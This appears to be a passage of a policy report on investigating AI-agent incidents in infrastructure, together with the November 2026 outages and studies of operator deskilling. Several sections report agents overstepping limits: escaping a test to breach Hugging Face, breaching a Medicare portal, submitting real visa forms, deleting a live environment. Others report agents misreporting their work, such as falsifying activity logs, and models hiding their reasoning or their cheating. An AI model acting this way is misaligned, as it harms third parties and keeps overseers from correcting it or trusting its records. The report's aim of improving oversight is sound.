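Investigators could know far more about an agent's mistake than about a person's. Nobody at Boeing's factory recorded who opened the door plug, but an agent's log can contain its instructions, every file it read, every command it ran and what each command did. In the Kiro case, a full log would show whether anyone had told the agent that customers were using the system, whether the agent checked this, and whether the engineer saw a request for approval.

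The log is good evidence only if the agent could not alter it. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, one agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, said the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. People falsify records too, but a maintenance agent may already have the permissions it needs to falsify its log. Operators can prevent this by having a separate system write the log to storage the agent cannot change.

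Investigators can also rerun an agent. They can give the same model the same instructions and files hundreds of times, whereas they can't return a mechanic to the same situation with no memory of what followed. Suppose an agent deletes a live system in 30 of 200 reruns, and the number falls to 2 when investigators add a line saying that customers are using the system. They would have good evidence that missing information contributed to the outage, and that labelling live systems would prevent most repeats. They could also vary the permissions, the task and the model version, and learn in a day what would take years to learn from accidents involving people.

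Reruns have limits, however. Models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. The agent may have been at fault even if a rerun ends well, and a rate of 30 in 200 does not explain why this particular run was one of the 30. Kiro reportedly deleted the environment it was working on, so investigators would need a copy made beforehand to repeat the event. They would also need the same model version, but developers retire old versions, and tests on a replacement would be evidence about a different maintainer. An agent might also behave more cautiously if the reconstruction looks like a test.

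Companies could solve some of these problems by saving the relevant data immediately after an incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends that the law specify which data leading developers must preserve. Without such a rule, evidence could disappear because nobody acted in time to save it, as happened with the cockpit recording of Flight 1282.

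The company under scrutiny also controls who sees the evidence. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, but it gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, access to material on the Hugging Face attack only from 26 June, and for only 18 days. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether the company had responded properly. OpenAI let them in voluntarily, which many companies would not have done. But the excluded questions were about the organisation, and questions of that kind led to the probable cause in the Boeing inquiry. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress complained that OpenAI had not yet released the relevant logs.

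Outsiders can still discover a surprising amount. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems*, reconstructed an incident at a public software library from the traces left there, without access to the agents' reasoning.

### Whether an agent's explanation counts as testimony

An investigator can ask an agent why it did something, and it will usually answer fluently, but it may have no special knowledge of the reason. When asked afterward, the model typically reads the log and composes a plausible account, much as an outsider would. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, which is more useful because it comes before the outcome, but this record may still leave out what determined the choice.

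Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to some multiple-choice questions and checking whether models mentioned them. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. A model could therefore give a coherent argument for an answer it had chosen for another reason.

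METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) found more encouraging results with harder hints. When a model had to work through several steps to use the hint, its written reasoning nearly always showed this. Written reasoning therefore seems to be better evidence of a complicated plan than of a small influence that needs no working out. Kiro's reasoning would probably show the plan if it had planned the deletion over many steps, but might never mention a single phrase in its instructions that had swayed its decision.

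Training can make the record less reliable. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Developers have since replaced the models used in all three studies, so the percentages may be out of date. Investigators would need to run similar tests on the model version in question before relying on its reasoning.

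People can also be wrong about their own motives. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of several pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. The shoppers tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality and denied that position had mattered. Still, a human witness usually remembers things that no record contains, such as a conversation in a corridor, while an agent in a new session has only the records someone gives it. The human may also face a penalty for lying.

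An agent's explanation is more useful as a lead to test than as testimony. If the agent says it deleted a system because the settings were corrupt, investigators can repair the settings, rerun the task and see whether it still deletes the system. They cannot test a person's explanation so directly. They would still need to interview the people who gave the agent its permissions, and the public heard about Kiro's role in the outage only because employees were willing to talk.

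### How long outsiders waited in 2026

Passengers on Flight 1282 knew at once that something had gone wrong. When an agent makes a mistake, the people affected may not notice, or may not know that an agent was involved. The table gives the waiting times for some incidents that became public in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage | Mid-December 2025 | February 2026, from the press |
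| Unfinished US visa applications sent by an Anthropic model | May and August 2026 | October |
| OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare data portal | June 2026 | September, when the government was told |
| False tip sent to Philadelphia police by an Anthropic model | July 2026 | Early October, when the police were told |

Australia's prime minister said the direct effects of the Medicare breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Philadelphia police complained of a delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip.

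Most of the Philadelphia delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. The visa applications happened because a practice copy of a government form failed to load. The model that was meant to fill it in found the real form and submitted that instead, 20 times. Such mistakes look like ordinary use unless somebody compares what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. A strict reporting deadline would do little about them, because the time limit usually starts when the company finds out.

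### What the law requires

California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have passed laws that require developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to report "critical safety incidents". All three laws define these incidents in the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

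The Kiro outage would not qualify as a reportable incident, since it injured nobody and there is no sign that the agent deceived anyone. A much worse maintenance failure might not qualify either. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill to rewrite the RAISE Act, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evaded control. If a grid operator authorises an agent to switch lines and the agent makes an honest mistake that causes a fatal blackout, it has not committed a crime or evaded control. The developer may then have nothing to report, unless a court reads "loss of control", a separate category, broadly enough to include the mistake.

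The duty also falls on the company that trained the model. When another company runs the agent, that company sets the permissions and probably has the most useful logs, but these laws do not require it to report.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has happened or have good reason to believe one has. The report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. The public can also submit reports. The state will keep developers' reports out of public records and, from 2028, publish anonymised totals each year.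 Users might learn from these totals that incidents were increasing, but not which developer or model to trust less.

California's law had its first serious test after the attack on Hugging Face. At a hearing in August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Legislators had made that outcome more likely when they amended the bill. A California State Assembly analysis lists changes that limited some categories to incidents that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Arnold and Llerena object that such laws require a developer to establish difficult facts, such as whether an agent meant to deceive, before it has to report anything, even though reports are meant to help establish those facts.

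The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering maintenance. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its definition of a serious incident includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But engineers eventually reverse most outages, so even a long one may not count unless it also seriously harms people, property or the environment. GovAI says that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

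Older laws on infrastructure fill part of the gap. The EU's NIS2 directive requires cloud companies and power suppliers, among others, to report significant disruptions, with a first warning within 24 hours. US telephone companies must report large outages to their federal regulator. These duties depend on how badly the service failed, so they apply whether a person or an agent made the mistake. However, regulators will have trouble noticing the same fault in two industries if they do not ask whether an agent was involved and which model version it used.

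The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer reports that the agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and share information about near misses. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The visa applications fit this definition, but the Kiro outage probably doesn't, because Kiro may have compromised no control if it stayed within its permissions. The outage also happened in normal operations, not in training or testing. Definitions based on escape or deception leave out agents that do damage using permissions they were given, and these agents are a large part of the maintenance problem.

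### Proposals for an independent investigator

Proposals to collect AI incident reports predate the events of 2026. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub, probably run by the federal standards institute. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* reports that, after the attack on Hugging Face, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the administration for an independent investigation with outside auditors. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) covers a group of experts' more ambitious call for a new federal investigative agency. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities will need investigative powers after serious incidents because they often cannot know beforehand which details they will want.

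GovAI proposes requiring independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during a developer's internal use. Developers would have to plan how to fix the failure, and someone would check that they had done it. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent was responsible. The registers proposed for open-source projects could help with this.

In November 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to create a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The Department of Homeland Security had set up a board for part of this job, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022, but dismissed its members in January 2025. That board could not compel evidence. Still, while investigating a breach of Microsoft's email service, it pressed the company about a public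 explanation of the cause that the evidence did not support, and Microsoft corrected the explanation. Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage has not had this kind of examination.

That history also shows how easily a government can remove a board it appoints. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, opposes a regulator controlled by the White House and prefers independent standards and auditing. Auditors are easier to protect from politicians, but Shapiro's warning about accountants who depend on their clients applies to them. A board with fixed terms and its own budget would be less exposed to pressure from politicians or clients, though Congress could still abolish it.

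### Secrecy, expertise and volume

Companies have reason to fear candid reports. Hoefer points out that a full account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help someone suing the company as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer also warns that reporting could lead to litigation. A representative of the Future Society, a think tank, replies in the same article that taking part would help a company show it had acted reasonably. She may be right about careful companies, but a careless one would still prefer not to report.

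In aviation, the investigators' report is kept out of lawsuits for damages, but the facts remain available. GovAI suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would give companies some legal protection for early and honest reports. This would work better than New York's blanket confidentiality, because a board could publish its findings and withhold only trade secrets and unrepaired security flaws. The safe harbour should also protect employees who talk to investigators.

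Expertise is harder to arrange. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire at New York's AI oversight office in September 2026, just over three months before the state's law takes effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Many of the people who could investigate a frontier model work for its developer or a competitor. An AI board could include parties with opposing interests, as the NTSB does. For example, Hugging Face could be represented in an inquiry into OpenAI, or a cloud company's customers in an inquiry into an outage. The board would still need enough specialists of its own to notice when all the parties were wrong.

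The most serious practical objection may be the volume of reports. People write the aviation reports that NASA collects, but software could flag thousands of near misses by agents every day. It would also be unclear how to count them. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which could count as one incident or 700. Overloaded officials might treat reports as routine, as FirstEnergy's staff treated earlier alarm failures.

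The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A light reporting duty is easier to extend to minor events if companies can group them. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic, aggregated reports, with urgent notice only for the most severe incidents. A cloud company could report each quarter how many times its agents had deleted or disabled a live system, with the cause and the model version. A board could then choose a few cases to investigate fully. The board should pick some at random, because a company that decides how to group events could easily hide a new kind of failure among familiar ones.

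## What the public was told about the outages of November 2026

The Kiro outage stayed out of the news for two months. The public noticed the failures of November 2026, which interrupted email, flights and bank payments within a week, but still depended on the operators to explain them. The explanations ranged from testimony before Congress to a one-sentence statement to reporters.

### Six days of failures

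Microsoft 365 failed first. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that its email service was down for nearly a day and that 450 million users could not reach their inboxes. Sources disagree about when the outage began. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives 11 November. Deutscher gives Thursday, which was 12 November, as does *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a list of that week's failures on a blog about software incidents. The later date is probably right. Microsoft traced the outage to two software faults, one of which had appeared the day before, which may explain the earlier date.

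On Friday 13 November the FAA, which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures across the country. On Monday 16 November a fault at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments, including some that involved other banks. On Tuesday 17 November the US National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble with its internal network for classified messages, and Apple's App Store, iCloud and Apple Pay also had problems. Hochstein lists four more outages from the same days, at Anthropic, United Airlines, Marriott and the payroll software company Workday.

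### A router in El Dorado, Arkansas

The contractor L3Harris maintains the network that carries radar data and radio calls to air traffic controllers, and has been replacing the network's copper lines with optical fibre. At a radio site in El Dorado, this meant installing a new Juniper router, which directs data between parts of the network and translates between its older and newer equipment.

The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, testified to a House committee on 1 December. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), he said technicians had first tried and failed to install the router on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, the router still had trouble because the fibre line was faulty. A technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of messages over the backup copper line.

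*Data Surge Linked to Nationwide FAA Outage* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which its older equipment could not handle. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar and radio signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The problem sometimes affected both the primary and backup lines, so the backup gave less protection than it seemed to, as at FirstEnergy in 2003. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the FAA stopped departures. Some frequencies and radars still worked, so controllers could keep talking to pilots and tracking their planes.

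L3Harris stabilised the network by cutting off El Dorado and a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where it had done similar work about three weeks earlier. Departures resumed at 8:15 p.m., after the longest nationwide ground stop since September 2001. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights but cautioned that the ground stop had not directly caused all of them (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 1.5 million passengers were affected over three days.

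The fault lay in work done by people. A technician forced the installation, his company monitored the network, and the FAA was supposed to supervise the company. No AI agent appears in any of their accounts. *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (Funk, 2026) reports that the technician was an Air Force veteran who had done this work many times, and that the same devices had been installed in the FAA's network at least 68 times without trouble. But if the lines worked properly then, those installations were little evidence of how the router would behave on a faulty line. The failed attempt in October was a better warning, and it is unclear whether anyone looked for its cause before the second visit. An AI agent told to finish the job might also have forced the installation. A rule to stop whenever the line fails a test would guard against this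 mistake by technicians and AI agents alike.

### Four explanations for one outage

The public waited 18 days for Bedford's explanation. On the day itself, the FAA mentioned only "communication issues" at several centres, while CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said a network update had caused a crash. Two days later, the agency named both sites and described the flood in published questions and answers, but said the root cause was still under investigation.

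On 30 November, the day before the hearing, L3Harris (2026) blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch to fibre, and said it had asked a manufacturer to change its software. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, replied that its device had worked as configured and that it did not make the router that needed new software. Bedford then blamed a bad installation and the faulty line, a finding that ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes as preliminary. On 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators that L3Harris had configured the router wrongly and monitored the network poorly.

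These explanations may all be partly true. A forced installation on a bad line could have exposed an incompatibility that nobody had noticed, and better monitoring could have shortened the outage. But HPE pointed to the installer, L3Harris pointed to the equipment, and the government had its own interest. After the outage, Duffy nearly doubled his funding request for the FAA, to $50 billion. President Trump called the system "ancient" and said that if the episode had a silver lining, it was that Congress now seemed willing to pay. Old equipment probably let the flood spread, but that doesn't explain why someone installed a router on a line that wasn't working.

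Bedford said he took full responsibility, and Duffy admitted that the FAA's oversight of the contractor was "not to the level we should have", as ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports. Duffy's department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris, including whether the company had misrepresented its testing. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not handed over test logs. The three topics in Duffy's memo all concern the contractor, although a full inquiry would also cover why the FAA's supervision was weak. Unlike the NTSB, the inspector general is part of the same department as the FAA.

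Hanson recalls a similar outage in 2009 that delayed 820 flights. The inspector general traced it to a router misconfigured by a technician from Harris, which later became part of L3Harris.

### What the five operators disclosed

The FAA case is unusual because several parties with different interests publicly described it. The table compares it with the other four cases and relies mainly on the sources Hochstein collected.

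| Operator | What it disclosed | What an outsider could conclude | What an outsider still could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Public questions and answers, then testimony | Which sites and equipment were involved, and how technicians stopped the flood | Why work went ahead after the failed attempt |
| Microsoft | A detailed report for customers and a shorter public version | Two software faults combined, one of them undetected for three months | What the faulty change was meant to fix |
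| JPMorgan Chase | A short post on X | A software bug affected the bank's own equipment | Which software, and whether a recent change was to blame |
| NSA | A short statement about scheduled maintenance | Little, until another official mentioned a security patch | How thoroughly anyone had tested the patch |
| Apple | A brief statement to the press | One of Apple's own updates caused the trouble | What the update was for, and whether a person or an agent made it |

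Microsoft's public version of its preliminary report was an abridged post by Charles Lamanna, one of its executives. Hochstein found the post so detailed that he put off summarising it until the final report. The full preliminary report seemed to be available only to customers, but someone posted what appeared to be a copy on Reddit, where others could read it without being sure it was genuine or complete. Customers are a useful audience for such a report because they can compare it with what they saw on their own systems, and some will complain publicly if it doesn't match. Hochstein could find no public report from Workday, but news sites and a university in Florida reported that Workday had told them its backup site had unexpectedly written to live databases.

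The public eventually learned more about what went wrong on a classified NSA network than about what went wrong with the App Store, so disclosure did not depend on how secretive an organisation usually is. The NSA's own statement mentioned only routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that a security patch had caused some systems to "not come back up".

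Brief statements also give other operators nothing to act on. A bank that read JPMorgan's post would not know which of its own systems to examine. By contrast, anyone who uses the same Juniper device can now check what it does on a faulty line, and the FAA has already gone through more than 60 similar routers and turned off the function that caused the flood. Apple might reasonably keep the details of its network private, but it could have said whether the update was a security patch and whether a person had approved it.

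### From a discovered flaw to a broken system

According to Deutscher, Clayton also gave a broader explanation for that week, saying that organisations were patching security flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI is a large part of the reason, since models have found thousands of flaws in recent months. Hochstein cites a report that bank executives and the NSA gave Congress a similar explanation.

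Each step of this explanation is plausible. An AI tool finds a flaw in widely used software, and the maintainers publish a patch. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers are using AI for this too, which gives everyone else less time to install the patch. If an operator spends two weeks testing the patch, the flaw stays open for that time, but an operator who installs it the same day may learn only afterwards that it disables something else. Prince Kohli, a software company's chief executive, told Deutscher that companies often rush out fixes "without fully understanding how those changes will affect interconnected systems".

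There is much less evidence from that week. Hochstein found reports that explicitly linked the trouble to security patching only for the NSA. In October an alert had gone out about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on. The flaws had been found with the help of AI. Clayton said that patching them had caused the NSA's trouble. His account establishes that a patch was involved, but not that haste was the problem, since a well-tested patch can also fail.

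The FAA's outage does not fit Clayton's explanation, because the contractor was replacing a copper line, not closing a security hole. Microsoft's outage involved a network fix that the company had begun installing in the summer, but the company did not say what the fix was for. JPMorgan and Apple disclosed too little to show whether their outages fit. Of the five cases, one supports the explanation, one contradicts it and three are undecided.

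Finding flaws is also only the first step. In a pilot run by GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, an AI tool called MDASH flagged thousands of possible flaws in six open-source projects, and checking reduced these to 99 private reports for the maintainers (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). Without that checking, the maintainers would have had to sort through the thousands themselves. MDASH uses teams of AI agents to look for flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*).

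Someone still has to fix a bug after its report has been checked. Trail of Bits' *Issues found*, a running count of one such effort, lists 2,036 potential bugs reported across 70 collections of code. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and another 213 fixes were waiting. The other 1,357, two-thirds of the total, had no fix listed, though some of those reports had been closed after a first check. Once a fix exists, every organisation that uses the software still has to install it without breaking its own systems. If AI speeds up the search but not the later work, known flaws accumulate and the people responsible for them have more reason to rush. AI agents could also help with the later work, for example by trying each patch on a copy of an operator's system.

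The public sees little of this queue because GitHub lets researchers report flaws privately, so that attackers don't learn of them before a fix is ready. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports record use of the service. But users cannot tell whether a project has no known flaws or 50 waiting for attention. Their first sign may be an urgent notice to update, or an outage when someone installs the update.

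### Rumours and denials

Someone whose email won't load sees much the same error whether the cause is an attack, a bad update, a worn-out part or an AI agent's mistake. People's existing fears therefore partly shape how they interpret an outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues found annoyance, confusion, jokes and conspiracy theories on social media. Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told them that seeing so many failures at once gave people "a sense of helplessness".

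When the FAA lifted its ground stop, the White House was already saying there was no indication of a "nefarious act". That was weak evidence against an attack, because nobody yet knew why the router had malfunctioned, and early in an investigation a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody has looked. Clayton's statement four days later was stronger evidence, because he said officials had looked "very closely" at the other outages and ruled out cyberattacks. The operators also attributed the outages to faults and updates, although some of their explanations were too brief to check.

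On 24 November, reporters learned from an anonymous source that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. Nothing in the reporting connected the breach to the outages, but anyone who already doubted the denials could have taken it as confirmation of their doubts. The leak is better evidence that the press can find out about attacks officials have not announced.

Some people also suspected AI, and Microsoft apparently felt the need to say that its outage did not stem from "AI / agents". Outsiders have less reason to rely on this denial than on a denial of a cyberattack. In 2023 US securities regulators began requiring listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks, so a company that falsely denied one would take a legal risk. No comparable rule covers an outage caused by an agent, as the Kiro case showed. Microsoft's denial plainly means that no agent brought down the service, but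 it is unclear whether it also covers a faulty fix that an engineer wrote with an AI tool's help. Microsoft may well be right on either reading, but nobody outside the company can check.

Blaming AI in general is no better supported, since no operator gave the demands of AI as the cause of these outages. Raj Rajarajan, a security researcher in London, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues to expect more such incidents as AI use grows, partly because much of today's infrastructure was not designed for the computing that AI needs. He may be right about future outages.

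Even when the cause of a failure stays hidden, people can learn which services they depend on, whether the backup worked and how long repairs took. They learn very little about how careful the maintainers are, because a single outcome is weak evidence of that. Someone who trusted Apple's engineers on 16 November had no good reason to lose much of that trust by the 18th.

### Whether outages are becoming more common

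Five serious failures in six days could be a coincidence, depending on how often such failures normally happen. If they occur independently at an average of one a week, a week with five or more would happen about once every five years. At an average of two a week, it would happen two or three times a year.

Press attention also affects how many outages are counted. After the ground stop, journalists were looking for outages, and some of those they reported were small. United's outage delayed fewer than 150 flights, and Marriott's affected sign-ins to its website and app. These might not have made national news in a quieter month. Grantham-Philips and colleagues ask whether such disruptions are the new normal, but they give no figures from earlier years.

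The available long-run data do not show a rise in outages, but they do not settle the question. In annual surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, the share of operators reporting an outage in the previous three years fell from 78 per cent in 2020 to 55 per cent in 2023. The surveys mostly cover buildings and equipment, so they could miss a bad patch that disables a service while the data centre runs normally. They also end before AI tools began finding so many software flaws. Nationwide ground stops are too rare to show a trend, since November's was only the third in 25 years.

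A count of outages could also mislead people about the quality of maintenance. If one patch in 1,000 causes an outage, operators who go from installing 2,000 patches a month to 6,000 will see outages rise from two a month to six, even though the maintainers are as careful as before. The extra patches may also have prevented attacks that would have done more harm than the outages. To tell whether maintenance had become more careless or just more frequent, the public would need to know how many changes operators made as well as how many went wrong. None of the five operators' public explanations included the number of changes made.

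## Experiments on whether supervisors keep their skills

Many of the safeguards described so far depend on a person noticing that a machine has gone wrong and taking over. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why automation can leave that person worse prepared. The more reliable a system is, the less often its operator steps in, and so the less practice the operator gets. Yet failures usually involve unusual conditions, which take more skill to handle than routine ones.

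### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft, where operators still have to watch the automatic system and take over if it fails. Experiments had shown that when little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it properly for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice if the alarms fail. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took more than an hour to notice that theirs had failed. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

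An operator who takes over needs to know how the plant behaves. People learn this by running the plant and seeing what happens, and they forget it if they rarely use it. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who suddenly has to replace a failed computer doesn't have time for that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

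Her paper draws on other people's research and contains no experiment of her own. Later studies have tested parts of her argument, mostly outside control rooms.

### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious growths on the screen. It came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares those doctors' colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those in the three months after.

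Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. If the two groups of patients were alike, about one patient in 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would previously have found. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Healthcare in Europe, called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

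However, the doctors all began using the tool within a few weeks, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and the doctors may have been more rushed. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as would happen if those initial rates had been unusually high by chance.

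Even if the tool caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They were still doing nearly half their procedures without AI, and three months is a short time to forget work they had done for an average of almost 28 years. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and focused when they work without it.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to that explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. The seven less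 experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it, which was not significantly different from their starting rate.

The trial does not rule out a modest loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five points. The timing also differed, as the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped entirely. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the tool.

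The Polish arrangement is more realistic for a control room, because a utility that buys an AI alarm filter will probably keep it. The danger comes on the day the filter is out of service, when an operator used to its help may look less carefully. A recovery in vigilance after a few weeks would come too late to help that day. The effect could also be stronger than in the clinic, since an endoscopist still steers the camera through every procedure, while an operator with a good filter may have little to do.

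### Pilots who noticed a fault but did not diagnose it

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied which skills pilots keep after years of flying with automation. They put 16 airline pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator and turned off different parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot what control movements to make, turned off. Most could still read the instruments and handle the controls well.

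The pilots did worse when they had to work out for themselves where the aircraft was and what came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this in one's head is "flat-out intellectual work". Without the navigation computer, three of the 16 descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning a landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

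The researchers also disabled the warnings that identify faulty instruments, then introduced three faults. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
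| All airspeed readings were false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault and said so, but many did not follow up. Five never looked at the working altimeters elsewhere in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their altitude. Automation therefore seems to threaten people's ability to interpret a warning sign more than their ability to notice one. Andres Freund noticed a half-second delay, but he found the xz backdoor only because he could trace the delay to its source. An operator or maintainer who is out of practice might also sense that something is wrong, but then accept the AI's explanation because they can't think of a better one.

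The study had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation, so it cannot show how much skill these pilots had lost. But Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which newly trained pilots stopped flying for four months. Their hand skills held up well, while their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse. In Casner and colleagues' own simulator sessions, pilots whose thoughts drifted more often from the flight made more navigational errors. Following the automation's work closely may therefore help people keep the skill, although weaker pilots may also be more prone to drift.

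### Programmers learning with and without AI

Future supervisors may never learn the skills. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who had to write two features using Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. The random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause than the Polish study.

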